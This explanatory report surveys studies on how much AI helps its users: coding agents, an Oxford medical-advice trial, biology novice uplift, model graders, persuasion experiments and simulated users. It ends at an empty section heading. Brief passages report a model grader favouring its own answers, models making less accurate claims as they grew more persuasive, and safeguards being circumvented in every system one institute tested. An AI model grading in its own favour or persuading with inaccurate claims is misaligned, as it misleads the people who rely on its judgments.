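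Records of AI use avoid errors of memory, but they don't show what people would have done without AI. METR (2026) analyzed coding-agent transcripts and treated the estimated time savings as a soft upper bound on the true benefit, partly because people use agents for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic assumptions and treating each line of code as equally good, Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree.

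METR also spent 11 weeks studying the pace of AI development at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and staff surveys and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

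The automated approach uses no human participants. METR (2026) proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human would make as much progress on a problem as the agent does. Above that budget, hiring people is the better value. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that each 1% improvement in the speedrun costs about $2,500 in human labour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, but the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did, and the agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. Researchers can repeat this test on each new model, but it doesn't measure how well a person and an agent work together. METR still thinks an experiment comparing work with and without AI would be very informative, though difficult to organise.

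METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, released at the end of November 2026, reports a pilot experiment in which nobody had to give up AI. Researchers randomly assigned participants to either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning an AI model (training it further on new data). The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

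This design removes the main reason developers had for refusing to take part, and because METR sets the task, they can't withhold tasks they would hate to do without AI. But it measures only the gain from one model to the next. If people with Opus 4.6 were slower than people without AI, as AI users were in METR's first study, part of the 1.8 speedup would only make up for lost time. The pilot also covers only one task, and Anthropic had already released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 by the time METR published it.

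## What do human studies find that tests without people miss?

Automated tests avoid some problems of human studies, such as participants dropping out, refusing to work without AI or improving with practice, but they can't show what goes wrong between a model and its user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues measured this for medical advice by giving the same problems to three models alone, to people using those models, and to people without them.

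### The Oxford medical-advice trial

The team, led from the University of Oxford, had three doctors write ten scenarios in which someone falls ill in everyday life. The illnesses ranged from a cold to bleeding around the brain. The doctors agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

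Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants played the patient in up to two scenarios. They chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The conditions they named counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. Each group gave 600 responses.

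The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions directly.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

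On average, the models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the models chose the right course of action in under 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group.

People with AI were worse at naming relevant conditions than the control group. The control group's odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). For example, if a third of the AI users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have.

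### Where the conversations failed

The table shows that the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full scenario. Participants then left it out of many of their final answers, which lowered the rate by at least another 34 points.

Participants had trouble telling the models' good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

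Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added more symptoms. One participant with gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A doctor would ask for these details, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

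The models also made mistakes. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly. An exam question would have included that detail, so a benchmark could not have revealed the problem.

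The participants were not ill, so they may have tried less hard than a frightened patient would, or thought more clearly. The models' 94.9% is also a generous comparison, because few patients could type a description as complete as one written by three doctors. The score still shows that the models had the medical knowledge, so participants did badly for some other reason.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

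The researchers then checked whether tests without people would have predicted these results. They compared each model's score on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, with the scores of participants who had used that model. The benchmark score was higher than the participants' score for naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and higher than their score for choosing a course of action in 26.

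The benchmark scores were always too high, and they were also largely unrelated to users' scores, so they gave little indication of where people would do relatively well or badly. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on exam questions about a condition while its users scored under 20% on the matching scenario. Some of the mismatch may be noise, because a few conditions had very few questions, such as tinnitus with six.

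Simulated patients came closer to the participants' average scores, but were hardly better at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult each of the three models. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the participants' results.

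The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations, they chose the right course of action either in all ten conversations or in none, whereas real participants given the same scenario differed from one another.

To test whether simulated patients' scores predicted people's scores, the researchers fitted a line relating the two across scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did 10 points better on a scenario, people did too. For the course of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the model. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation had no predictive value. Each line is based on only ten scenarios, but even the upper ends of the slopes' margins of error don't exceed 0.62.

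### Novices who did better with AI

AI gave people a large advantage in a study of biology questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used eight computer-based benchmarks on topics that matter for preventing biological attacks. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who could program, typically did one coding task each, either with or without AI. AI users could consult several models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The longest task allowed 13 hours.

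Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, compared with 22% for experts without AI. Because only ten people answered all the written questions, it is uncertain how well the result applies to other novices. Some participants also had experience testing language models.

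Despite this gain, the AI alone often did better than novices using it. On a test of molecular biology techniques, the models alone scored 49%, while novices using AI scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 61% and 42%. The conditions favoured the novices, who had up to an hour and a half per question and several models to compare.

There were exceptions. On a test about human pathogens, novices with AI and the average model both scored 41%. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model scored 21%, but a few participants had found questions from that exam online, which may explain part of their lead. In a long virology task, AI gave no significant advantage, perhaps because the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so participants had much less searching to do.

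About 83% of novices tried to verify the AI's answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher, which suggests that some novices gave up correct answers after doubting them. Many Oxford participants also failed to use a correct suggestion.

The two studies probably reached different conclusions about whether AI helped because their tasks differed. Novices could give the model a complete biology question, whereas the Oxford participants acted as patients and had to decide what to mention. The internet was also a much better alternative to AI in the Oxford trial, because official websites explain common illnesses in plain language. Novices who searched for answers to the biology questions reached only about 5% accuracy.

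### Written tasks and physical tasks

A person who can write a good laboratory plan may still be unable to carry it out. In a study described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). But in Active Site's laboratory trial, AI made no significant difference to whether novices completed the work.

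Both results can be true. Suppose that 20% of novices can write a feasible plan without AI. Odds 4.7 times as high would raise that to 54%. If only one in ten people with a feasible plan has the manual skill to carry it out, then:

success without AI = 20% × 10% = 2%

success with AI = 54% × 10% = 5.4%

AI has more than doubled the success rate, but the difference is only 3.4 percentage points. Researchers would need about 480 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it, about six times as many as Active Site had.

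A written test can also overstate how much AI helps a beginner. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions with technical terms and the right details. A novice may not know what to ask next or may not notice a wrong answer. In their trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading about it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, likewise treats skill as a bigger barrier than knowledge for many untrained people.

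### Model graders and human experts

People matter at the scoring stage too, because a model grader's scores can differ from an expert's.

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five model graders with six Rwandan clinicians. The study used 524 questions from community health workers, each answered by five AI models and a local clinician. The clinicians scored every answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus and potential for harm, and discussed any large disagreements. Williams and colleagues counted a model grader as equivalent on a criterion if they were at least 95% sure that its expected score was within 0.2 points of the clinicians'.

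The best grader, Claude Opus 4.1, gave scores equivalent to the clinicians' on four of the 11 criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight. Combining several graders, with weights chosen to fit the clinicians' scores, raised the number of equivalent criteria to five. All five graders did badly on demographic bias. They gave nearly every answer a perfect score, while clinicians saw problems in some. Gemini and Claude also favoured long answers far more than the clinicians did.

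The graders in this study had instructions and four examples, but no special training. Newer models grade better on some tasks. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) assembled 9,217 physician scores and tested graders including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five clinical tasks. On three tasks, the best commercial model agreed with physicians at least as often as physicians agreed with each other, but no model did so on all five. On one set of difficult diagnoses, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time and Claude only 28%.

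Graders are often too lenient, which is more dangerous in medicine than being too harsh. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four graders with clinicians on 50 answers to questions that lacked important information. In total, the graders made 54 errors by accepting answers that clinicians considered inappropriate, and 11 by rejecting answers that clinicians accepted. GPT-5.5 was among the most lenient, although its predecessor GPT-5 had been harsh on the Rwandan answers. A grader's bias changes with the task and perhaps with the version, so researchers can't measure it once and subtract it from every later score.

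An AI grader may also favour its own answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), GPT-5.5 did this so strongly that its rankings correlated negatively with those of specialists. However, Buckley and colleagues found no systematic preference of this kind in the three commercial models they tested.

Human experts are also an imperfect standard. In the study of missing information, one clinician accepted 52% of the answers and another accepted 70%. The Rwandan clinicians tended to give higher scores to answers written by other clinicians. Williams and colleagues treat this as a bias, though those answers may have been better in ways the models missed.

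Graders do much better on narrow tasks. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), graders picked out diagnoses from a model's answer or checked whether the model had changed its answer, and a clinician confirmed at least 95% of what they identified. Bean and colleagues similarly used GPT-4o to list the conditions mentioned in each Oxford conversation.

### What automated tests do better

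Automated tests are easy to repeat and can cover far more cases than human studies. The Oxford trial needed 1,298 people to test three models in ten scenarios. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) measured how often 19 models gave in to simulated patients in three emergency-care scenarios, for 57 combinations of model and scenario. Its graders agreed almost perfectly with two clinicians on whether a model had given in. But they missed a rarer behaviour, avoidance, which they found in none of 95 conversations, while one clinician found it in five and the other in ten.

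Scoring is cheaper too. In the Rwandan study, even the most expensive grader cost about 12 cents per answer, compared with $9.17 for a clinician. The graders were also very consistent when they scored the same answers again, although that doesn't show their scores were correct.

Bad advice from a model can't harm a simulated patient, whereas the Oxford trial had to use invented illnesses to avoid harming its human participants.

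The main advantage of testing a model alone for dangerous capabilities is that it can reveal help that novices fail to get from the model. On the molecular biology test, a user who submitted the best model's answers would have scored about twice as high as the novices did. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

A model tested alone can still seem less capable than it would be with a skilled user. In the long virology task, two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and Zhang and colleagues scored each refusal as zero, although a determined user would try again. The UK AI Security Institute has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested. It also found in late 2024 that adding the best available software tools and instructions raised models' success on a programming benchmark by almost 40%.

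### Which way each method errs

| Method | Source of error | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full problem | Nobody has to describe the problem, or understand and use the answer | Overstates what ordinary users achieve |
| Model alone, given one attempt | Refusals count as failures, and the model may lack tools | Understates what skilled users achieve |
| Simulated users | They get more out of the model than people do, and vary less | Overstated people's scores in the Oxford trial |
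| Model graders | They reward length and overlook some faults | Often too generous, but depends on the grader and task |
| Human trial with novices | Participants have little skill with AI or time to acquire it | Understates what skilled users achieve |
| Human trial with written tasks | Nobody has to carry out the plan | Can overstate the benefit for physical work |

Which of these errors matters most depends on the decision. For a health service considering a chatbot for patients, the main danger is overestimating how much it helps them, so a high exam score is weak evidence that the chatbot is safe to offer. When a developer is assessing whether a model could help someone make a weapon, the main danger is underestimating that help. An experienced biologist might benefit from the model even if novices in a trial gain nothing, and a low score for the model alone is reassuring only if the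 testers tried as hard as an attacker would.

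## Can an old result say anything about a newer model?

Bean and colleagues collected the last responses for the Oxford trial of medical advice on 14 October 2024. They submitted their paper in May 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it on 9 February 2026, almost 16 months after the last participant finished. Critics soon objected that the models tested were out of date.

### The dispute over the Oxford trial

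One critic, *New York Times* technology columnist Kevin Roose, pointed out that participants had used only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, according to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*. OpenAI had since moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life" because someone may release a better system a week after the results appear.

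An OpenAI spokesperson made a similar argument in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article. The spokesperson said that the company had phased out the model in the trial and that its current models were much better at answering health questions, citing internal data that showed fewer mistakes, including in potentially urgent situations.

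The computer scientist Ehud Reiter defended the trial in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, though he agrees that nobody should care whether one obsolete model beat another. All three models did well when they had the full scenario but much worse when a person had to explain it. Because models from three companies failed in the same way, the cause is more likely to be something they share than a quirk of one product. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI has the medical knowledge but "people struggle to get useful advice from it". The problem reminded Nathalie Volkheimer, a user-experience specialist quoted in VentureBeat's *Just add humans*, of the early days of internet search.

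Reiter also says that critics who believe a newer model does much better at this task should show it with experimental data. OpenAI's figures don't quite do that, because they concern the models' mistakes, and the models' lack of medical knowledge was not the main reason participants failed to name the right conditions. The figures are more relevant to choosing a course of action, which the models alone got right only 56% of the time.

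Roose and Reiter can both be right, because the trial's scores do not estimate how people would do with GPT-5.2, but they do show that a knowledgeable model can fail to help its users. Neither point establishes whether newer models still fail this way. Bean and colleagues wrote that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but that it was unclear whether real users would benefit.

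### Trials with newer models

To find out whether the gap has shrunk, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with a newer model, testing the model alone, people using it, and people without it. No published trial appears to have done this with the models of 2025 or 2026, though several studies cover part of the question.

Two of them changed how the chatbot conducts the conversation. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people compared an ordinary model with a version that asks for missing context, and they preferred the second. They judged how helpful and relevant the conversations were, which doesn't show whether they reached the right conclusion.

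In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that prepares patients for a doctor's appointment by gathering their history and helping them list questions. They randomly assigned 802 adults in the US to this chatbot or to one that used the same model with minimal instructions. Clinicians who did not know which chatbot a patient had used rated the visit-preparation chatbot higher. The design of a conversation can therefore matter even when the model stays the same. But the study compared two chatbots, so it can't show whether patients would have done as well with a search engine.

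Brodeur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. Their system, AMIE, took histories from real patients before urgent care appointments. Every patient used the AI, with no comparison group, so the study can show that the system is feasible and acceptable but not that it improved patients' understanding.

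Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, the registration of a randomized trial in China, describes the design closest to the Oxford trial's. It assigns members of the public to use the DeepSeek model or a search engine, and the researchers also plan to compare their results with those of the model alone and of doctors. That would directly measure the gap between how the model performs alone and how people perform with it, although for a different model, population and health system.

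### Scores, mechanisms and trends

How long a result stays useful depends on what kind of claim researchers draw from it.

| Finding | Example | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| A score for one model | People using GPT-4o rarely named the right condition | The model, its interface, the task and the users |
| A causal mechanism | People leave out symptoms, so they get worse advice | What people leave out, and how the chatbot responds |
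| A trend across models | Each new generation of models saves workers more time | The way progress in models turns into benefits for users |

Scores can quickly become outdated, and so can conclusions that depend on them. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, describe an earlier experiment in which Claude 3.5 was about as persuasive as ordinary campaign advertisements. In August 2025, they tested four newer models. A conversation with a chatbot raised support for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a campaign-style video. Anyone relying on the earlier result would have underestimated these models.

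A mechanism found in a study of an older model can apply to newer ones only if the conditions it depends on still hold. People left out symptoms in the Oxford trial and may keep doing so for years, but the chatbot's response is easier to change. In the article that The Star reprinted, Bean said chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do, instead of relying on users to write the perfect question.

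OpenAI said its current models are roughly six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version. It is hard to tell how much this matters without the starting rate, since a sixfold increase could mean going from 2% to 12% or from 15% to 90%. Follow-up questions also wouldn't solve everything, as one Oxford participant deliberately held back information to check the chatbot's suggestions against it.

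A rough calculation shows how much better questioning could achieve. The Oxford models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, and at most 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. If the participants who got it right took the condition from the chatbot, about half of the useful conversations led to a correct answer. Now suppose that a newer chatbot asks such good questions that it mentions a relevant condition 95% of the time, as the models did when they had the full scenario, and that people still use half of what they get:

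share of correct final answers = 95% × 50% = 47.5%

This is roughly how well the control group did with search engines and other ordinary sources, so better questions alone would remove the chatbot users' disadvantage without giving them an advantage. To do better than a search engine, the chatbot would also have to make its correct suggestions easier to recognise.

### A mechanism that did not carry over

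Research on political persuasion shows how a mechanism found in older models can fail to hold in newer ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking with a model for an average of nine minutes. The model argued for a fixed position on one of 707 issues, and the researchers randomly assigned its persuasion strategy.

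The most effective strategy was an "information prompt", which told the model to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points relative to the control group, compared with 8.3 points for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Strategies that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade better. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that models persuade largely by giving people a lot of information, even though the claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive.

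Chen and colleagues then used the same information prompt on newer models. Their first study had 12,988 participants. New models came out shortly after it began, so they ran a second study with 6,157 people that November. The table shows how much the share of people who agreed with the chatbot's position increased, in percentage points.

| Model | Study | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
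| GPT-4.1 | August 2025 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The information prompt nearly halved GPT-5's effect. Chen and colleagues report that it helped Claude and Grok, but those gains are small compared with their margins of error. The loss for OpenAI's models is better supported because it appeared in both studies. It also reverses the pattern in the earlier British experiments, where GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were most persuasive with this prompt.

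To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues had a model grader rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Opinions tended to change more in conversations where the chatbot urged people to do something, such as sign a petition, but not in those where it used named sources and numbers. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 urged people to act far more often than usual, so an instruction to concentrate on facts may have displaced a more effective strategy. The link between urging action and opinion change is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign the strategies at random.

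The two teams also studied different people and issues, so newer models may not be the only reason they disagree. But Chen and colleagues randomly assigned participants to models within each study, so differences between participants probably don't explain why the prompt hurt GPT so much more than Claude.

Their ranking of developers did last. Claude was the most persuasive and Grok the least in both studies, even though the Claude, Gemini and GPT models were all newer in the second. Reiter considers rankings of obsolete models the least useful kind of result, yet this one held when the models changed, at least over three months. Researchers have to test whether a finding lasts, even when it looks like a general explanation of how people respond.

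### Making the model a variable

A trial of one model can't show how results change from model to model. Comparing separate trials is also difficult, because each has its own participants, tasks and dates. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to many models at once. Researchers can then arrange the models by a quantity such as training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and fit a line:

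effect = a + b × log₁₀(training compute)

The slope, b, is the change in the effect for each tenfold increase in compute. Across all the models, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a slope of 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13).

This average combines groups of models with different slopes. After training a model on huge amounts of text, developers adjust how it behaves, a stage known as post-training. For open models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way, the slope was 1.83 points. For models post-trained by their developers, it was 0.32, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so there may be no trend at all. These are the models whose successors people most want to predict.

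In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, the economist Ali Merali (2024) applied the same design to work, giving 300 professional translators one of 13 models or no AI. Across 1,800 tasks, a tenfold increase in compute made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations.

Merali's second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), tested over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models and a control group. Their tasks, such as revising a financial report or evaluating contracts, took about 26 minutes on average. Experienced professionals graded the work, and a good grade raised the pay from $15 to $30.

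Here, a tenfold increase in compute cut the time by about 6%, half the effect on translators' speed. If compute made no difference, chance would produce a trend at least this strong about three times in ten (p ≈ 0.31). The trend with release date was clearer, with time falling 8% for each year of model progress (p ≈ 0.04). However, Merali places workers without AI at month zero on this scale. If the fitted line includes them, part of the 8% comes from having any AI at all rather than a newer model.

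The quality results are directly relevant to the Oxford dispute. On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.5 out of 7. The weakest models alone scored between 3.3 and 3.7, and people who used them scored about 4.3. The strongest models alone scored between 5 and 6, but people who used them also scored only about 4.3, so they would have done better to submit the model's answer unchanged.

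In these tasks, a better model widened the gap between what it could do alone and what people achieved with it. This supports the worry that a newer medical chatbot might score higher on its own without helping patients more. But the evidence is indirect, and the translators' grades did improve with compute. The rate at which results improve with compute in one occupation is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another, let alone among people seeking medical advice.

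### Predicting the next model

To predict the effect of a new model from a fitted line, researchers start with a model they have already tested and add the expected gain from extra compute:

predicted effect = known effect + b × log₁₀(new compute ÷ old compute)

The next table applies this to four models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, starting from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and using their slope of 1.59. The developers do not publish compute figures, so the ones here are outside estimates.

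| Model | Compute relative to the older GPT-4o | Predicted effect (points) | Measured effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 1 | Starting point | 8.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 10.3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 1 | 8.6 | 11.8 |

The prediction is fairly close for GPT-4.5, more than a point too high for Grok-3, and three points too low for the newer GPT-4o. A real forecast would be harder, since the slope here is partly based on these same models.

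The two versions of GPT-4o had about the same compute but different post-training, and Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a 3.5-point difference between them in a direct comparison. A developer would need about 160 times as much compute to gain that much at the average rate of 1.59 points per tenfold increase. The interval around that rate, from 1.07 to 2.13, describes only the uncertainty about the average trend, and a single model can be far from that trend.

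Extrapolating over a longer period adds more assumptions. Merali projects the 8% annual reduction five years ahead, to the middle of the coming decade, when a task would take 0.92⁵, or 66%, of the time it takes with current models. AI had already raised earnings per minute by 81%, so the combined gain would be:

1.813 ÷ 0.92⁵ − 1 = 175%

Multiplying this by the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%) and labour's share of costs (57%) gives a rise in US productivity of about 20% over the decade. Merali's earlier estimate, based on the translation experiment, was at least 6.9%. The newer figure is based on at most about three years of model releases and on tasks that took less than an hour. It also assumes that the mix of tasks in the economy stays fixed, although people change what they work on when AI makes some tasks quicker.

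### New interfaces and abilities

A fitted trend can also fail because people start using models differently. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier comparison of 24 models measured persuasion with a single message. Hackenburg and colleagues tested both formats and found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points more than a message it had written. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points. Based on the slope they fitted between compute and persuasion, a developer would need about 70 times as much compute to match even the smaller gain. Even a line that fit the single-message results perfectly could have missed the effect of letting people reply.

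Merali's second experiment has a similar limit. Each year of model progress cut the time needed for analysis and writing tasks by 10.7%. For tasks that required several steps with other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the reduction was 4.8% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the participants had only a text chat with limited access to tools, which Merali says may understate what current models can do. The slower trend applies to people who carry out the steps themselves with advice from a chatbot, and provides little evidence about an agent that opens the spreadsheet, makes the chart and sends the email.

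As coding agents spread, METR went in about a year from thinking that AI slowed programmers down to thinking that it probably sped them up. A trend fitted only to data from the earlier tools would have missed how people work with agents.

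## Can a language model stand in for a person using a chatbot?

Researchers can use simulated users to run thousands of conversations with a new model on the day it comes out, instead of waiting for a new trial with people. The simulated patients in the Oxford trial did better than real participants and varied less, but they all came from one model with one set of instructions, so this result may not hold for simulated users built in other ways.

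### How a simulated user works

τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, is a typical example. Researchers give the simulator a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and often a profile of the customer. The simulator writes an opening message and the agent replies. A program adds each message to the transcript and passes it to the other model, so the two take turns as a customer and an agent would.

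The simulated conversation also needs a stopping rule. People leave once they have what they want, but a language model will keep replying as long as a program prompts it. The simulator can usually signal that the user has finished, and the program sets a limit in case it never does. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) let their simulators stop only after the fourth turn and capped every conversation at ten turns.

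The last step is to score the conversation. In τ-bench, software checks whether the agent left the booking database in the correct state. For tasks without a checkable answer, a model grader can rate the transcript, or the simulator can rate the model it just talked to. Even the database check is a poor guide to what customers think. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, and they judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful.

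### Assistants that play users

Most user simulators are ordinary assistant models told to act as users. Developers have trained these models to be clear, polite and thorough, which real users often aren't. According to *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), researchers have repeatedly found that these simulators fall back into the assistant role, and that benchmarks using them overestimate how well agents perform.

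Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared 31 simulators with people on the same tasks. When GPT-4o simulated the user, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulators also tended to give names and order numbers at once and complained less. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest one.

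More detailed instructions may not help. When the team gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on these findings, some of its behavior became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Simulators can also exaggerate a persona. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), a model grader scored how well messages matched a persona, and prompted simulators scored 0.96, while real users' messages scored 0.89.

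### Training on real users' messages

The alternative is to train a model to imitate users. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) used 343,951 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT, to train a model to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's, as is usual. GPT-4o summarised what each user wanted, and the new model learned to produce the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far. It also learned to output a marker where the real user had stopped. The team kept the summaries vague because a simulator given a detailed one mostly repeats it.

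The resulting model, UserLM-8b, wrote much more like a person. An AI-text detector rated its messages 80% likely to be human-written on average, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. It was also far better at ending conversations where real users had ended them. As the assistant on 65 coding and maths tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

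Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic, but they didn't have people do the same tasks. The lower score shows that UserLM-8b was harder to help, but a simulator can be harder to help than people are. In the τ-bench comparison, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 for overall similarity to people, below GPT-4o's 71.2, and the agent succeeded less often with it than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to UserLM-8b's difficulty following complicated role instructions.

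Imitating exact words also has a drawback, since the same person might write "bad idea" one day and "not a good start" the next. In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model, HumanLM, to infer a person's state of mind, such as their goal, emotion and stance, before writing a response. A model grader rewarded it when that state fitted the person's real response. Across six datasets, HumanLM scored 16.3% higher on average than the best alternative. On conversations with chatbots, it scored only 4.3% higher, with 6.08 out of 100 against 5.83. In a separate study, 111 people responded to Reddit posts and compared simulated responses with their own. They rated 55.9% of HumanLM's responses as at least mostly similar, against 45.0% for the next best simulator.

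In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator to pass as a particular person. Given the person's earlier messages, a grader model compares a real reply with a simulated one. It scores the pair from 1 (the real reply seems more likely to be the person's) to 7 (the simulated reply does).

reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) ÷ 6

A tie (s = 4) earns 0.5, and any score of 5 or more earns 0.67. Without this cap, the simulator could earn more by seeming more human than people do, which happened in early experiments.

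When human judges had to choose which of two chat replies was real, they picked the simulated one 57% of the time. With another simulator, trained to match the content of real replies, they did so 50% of the time. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so 57% suggests that the first simulator fitted the judges' idea of a user slightly better than real users did. The judges compared only single replies, which are easier to simulate than a whole conversation.

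### PRISM-X: people and their simulated counterparts

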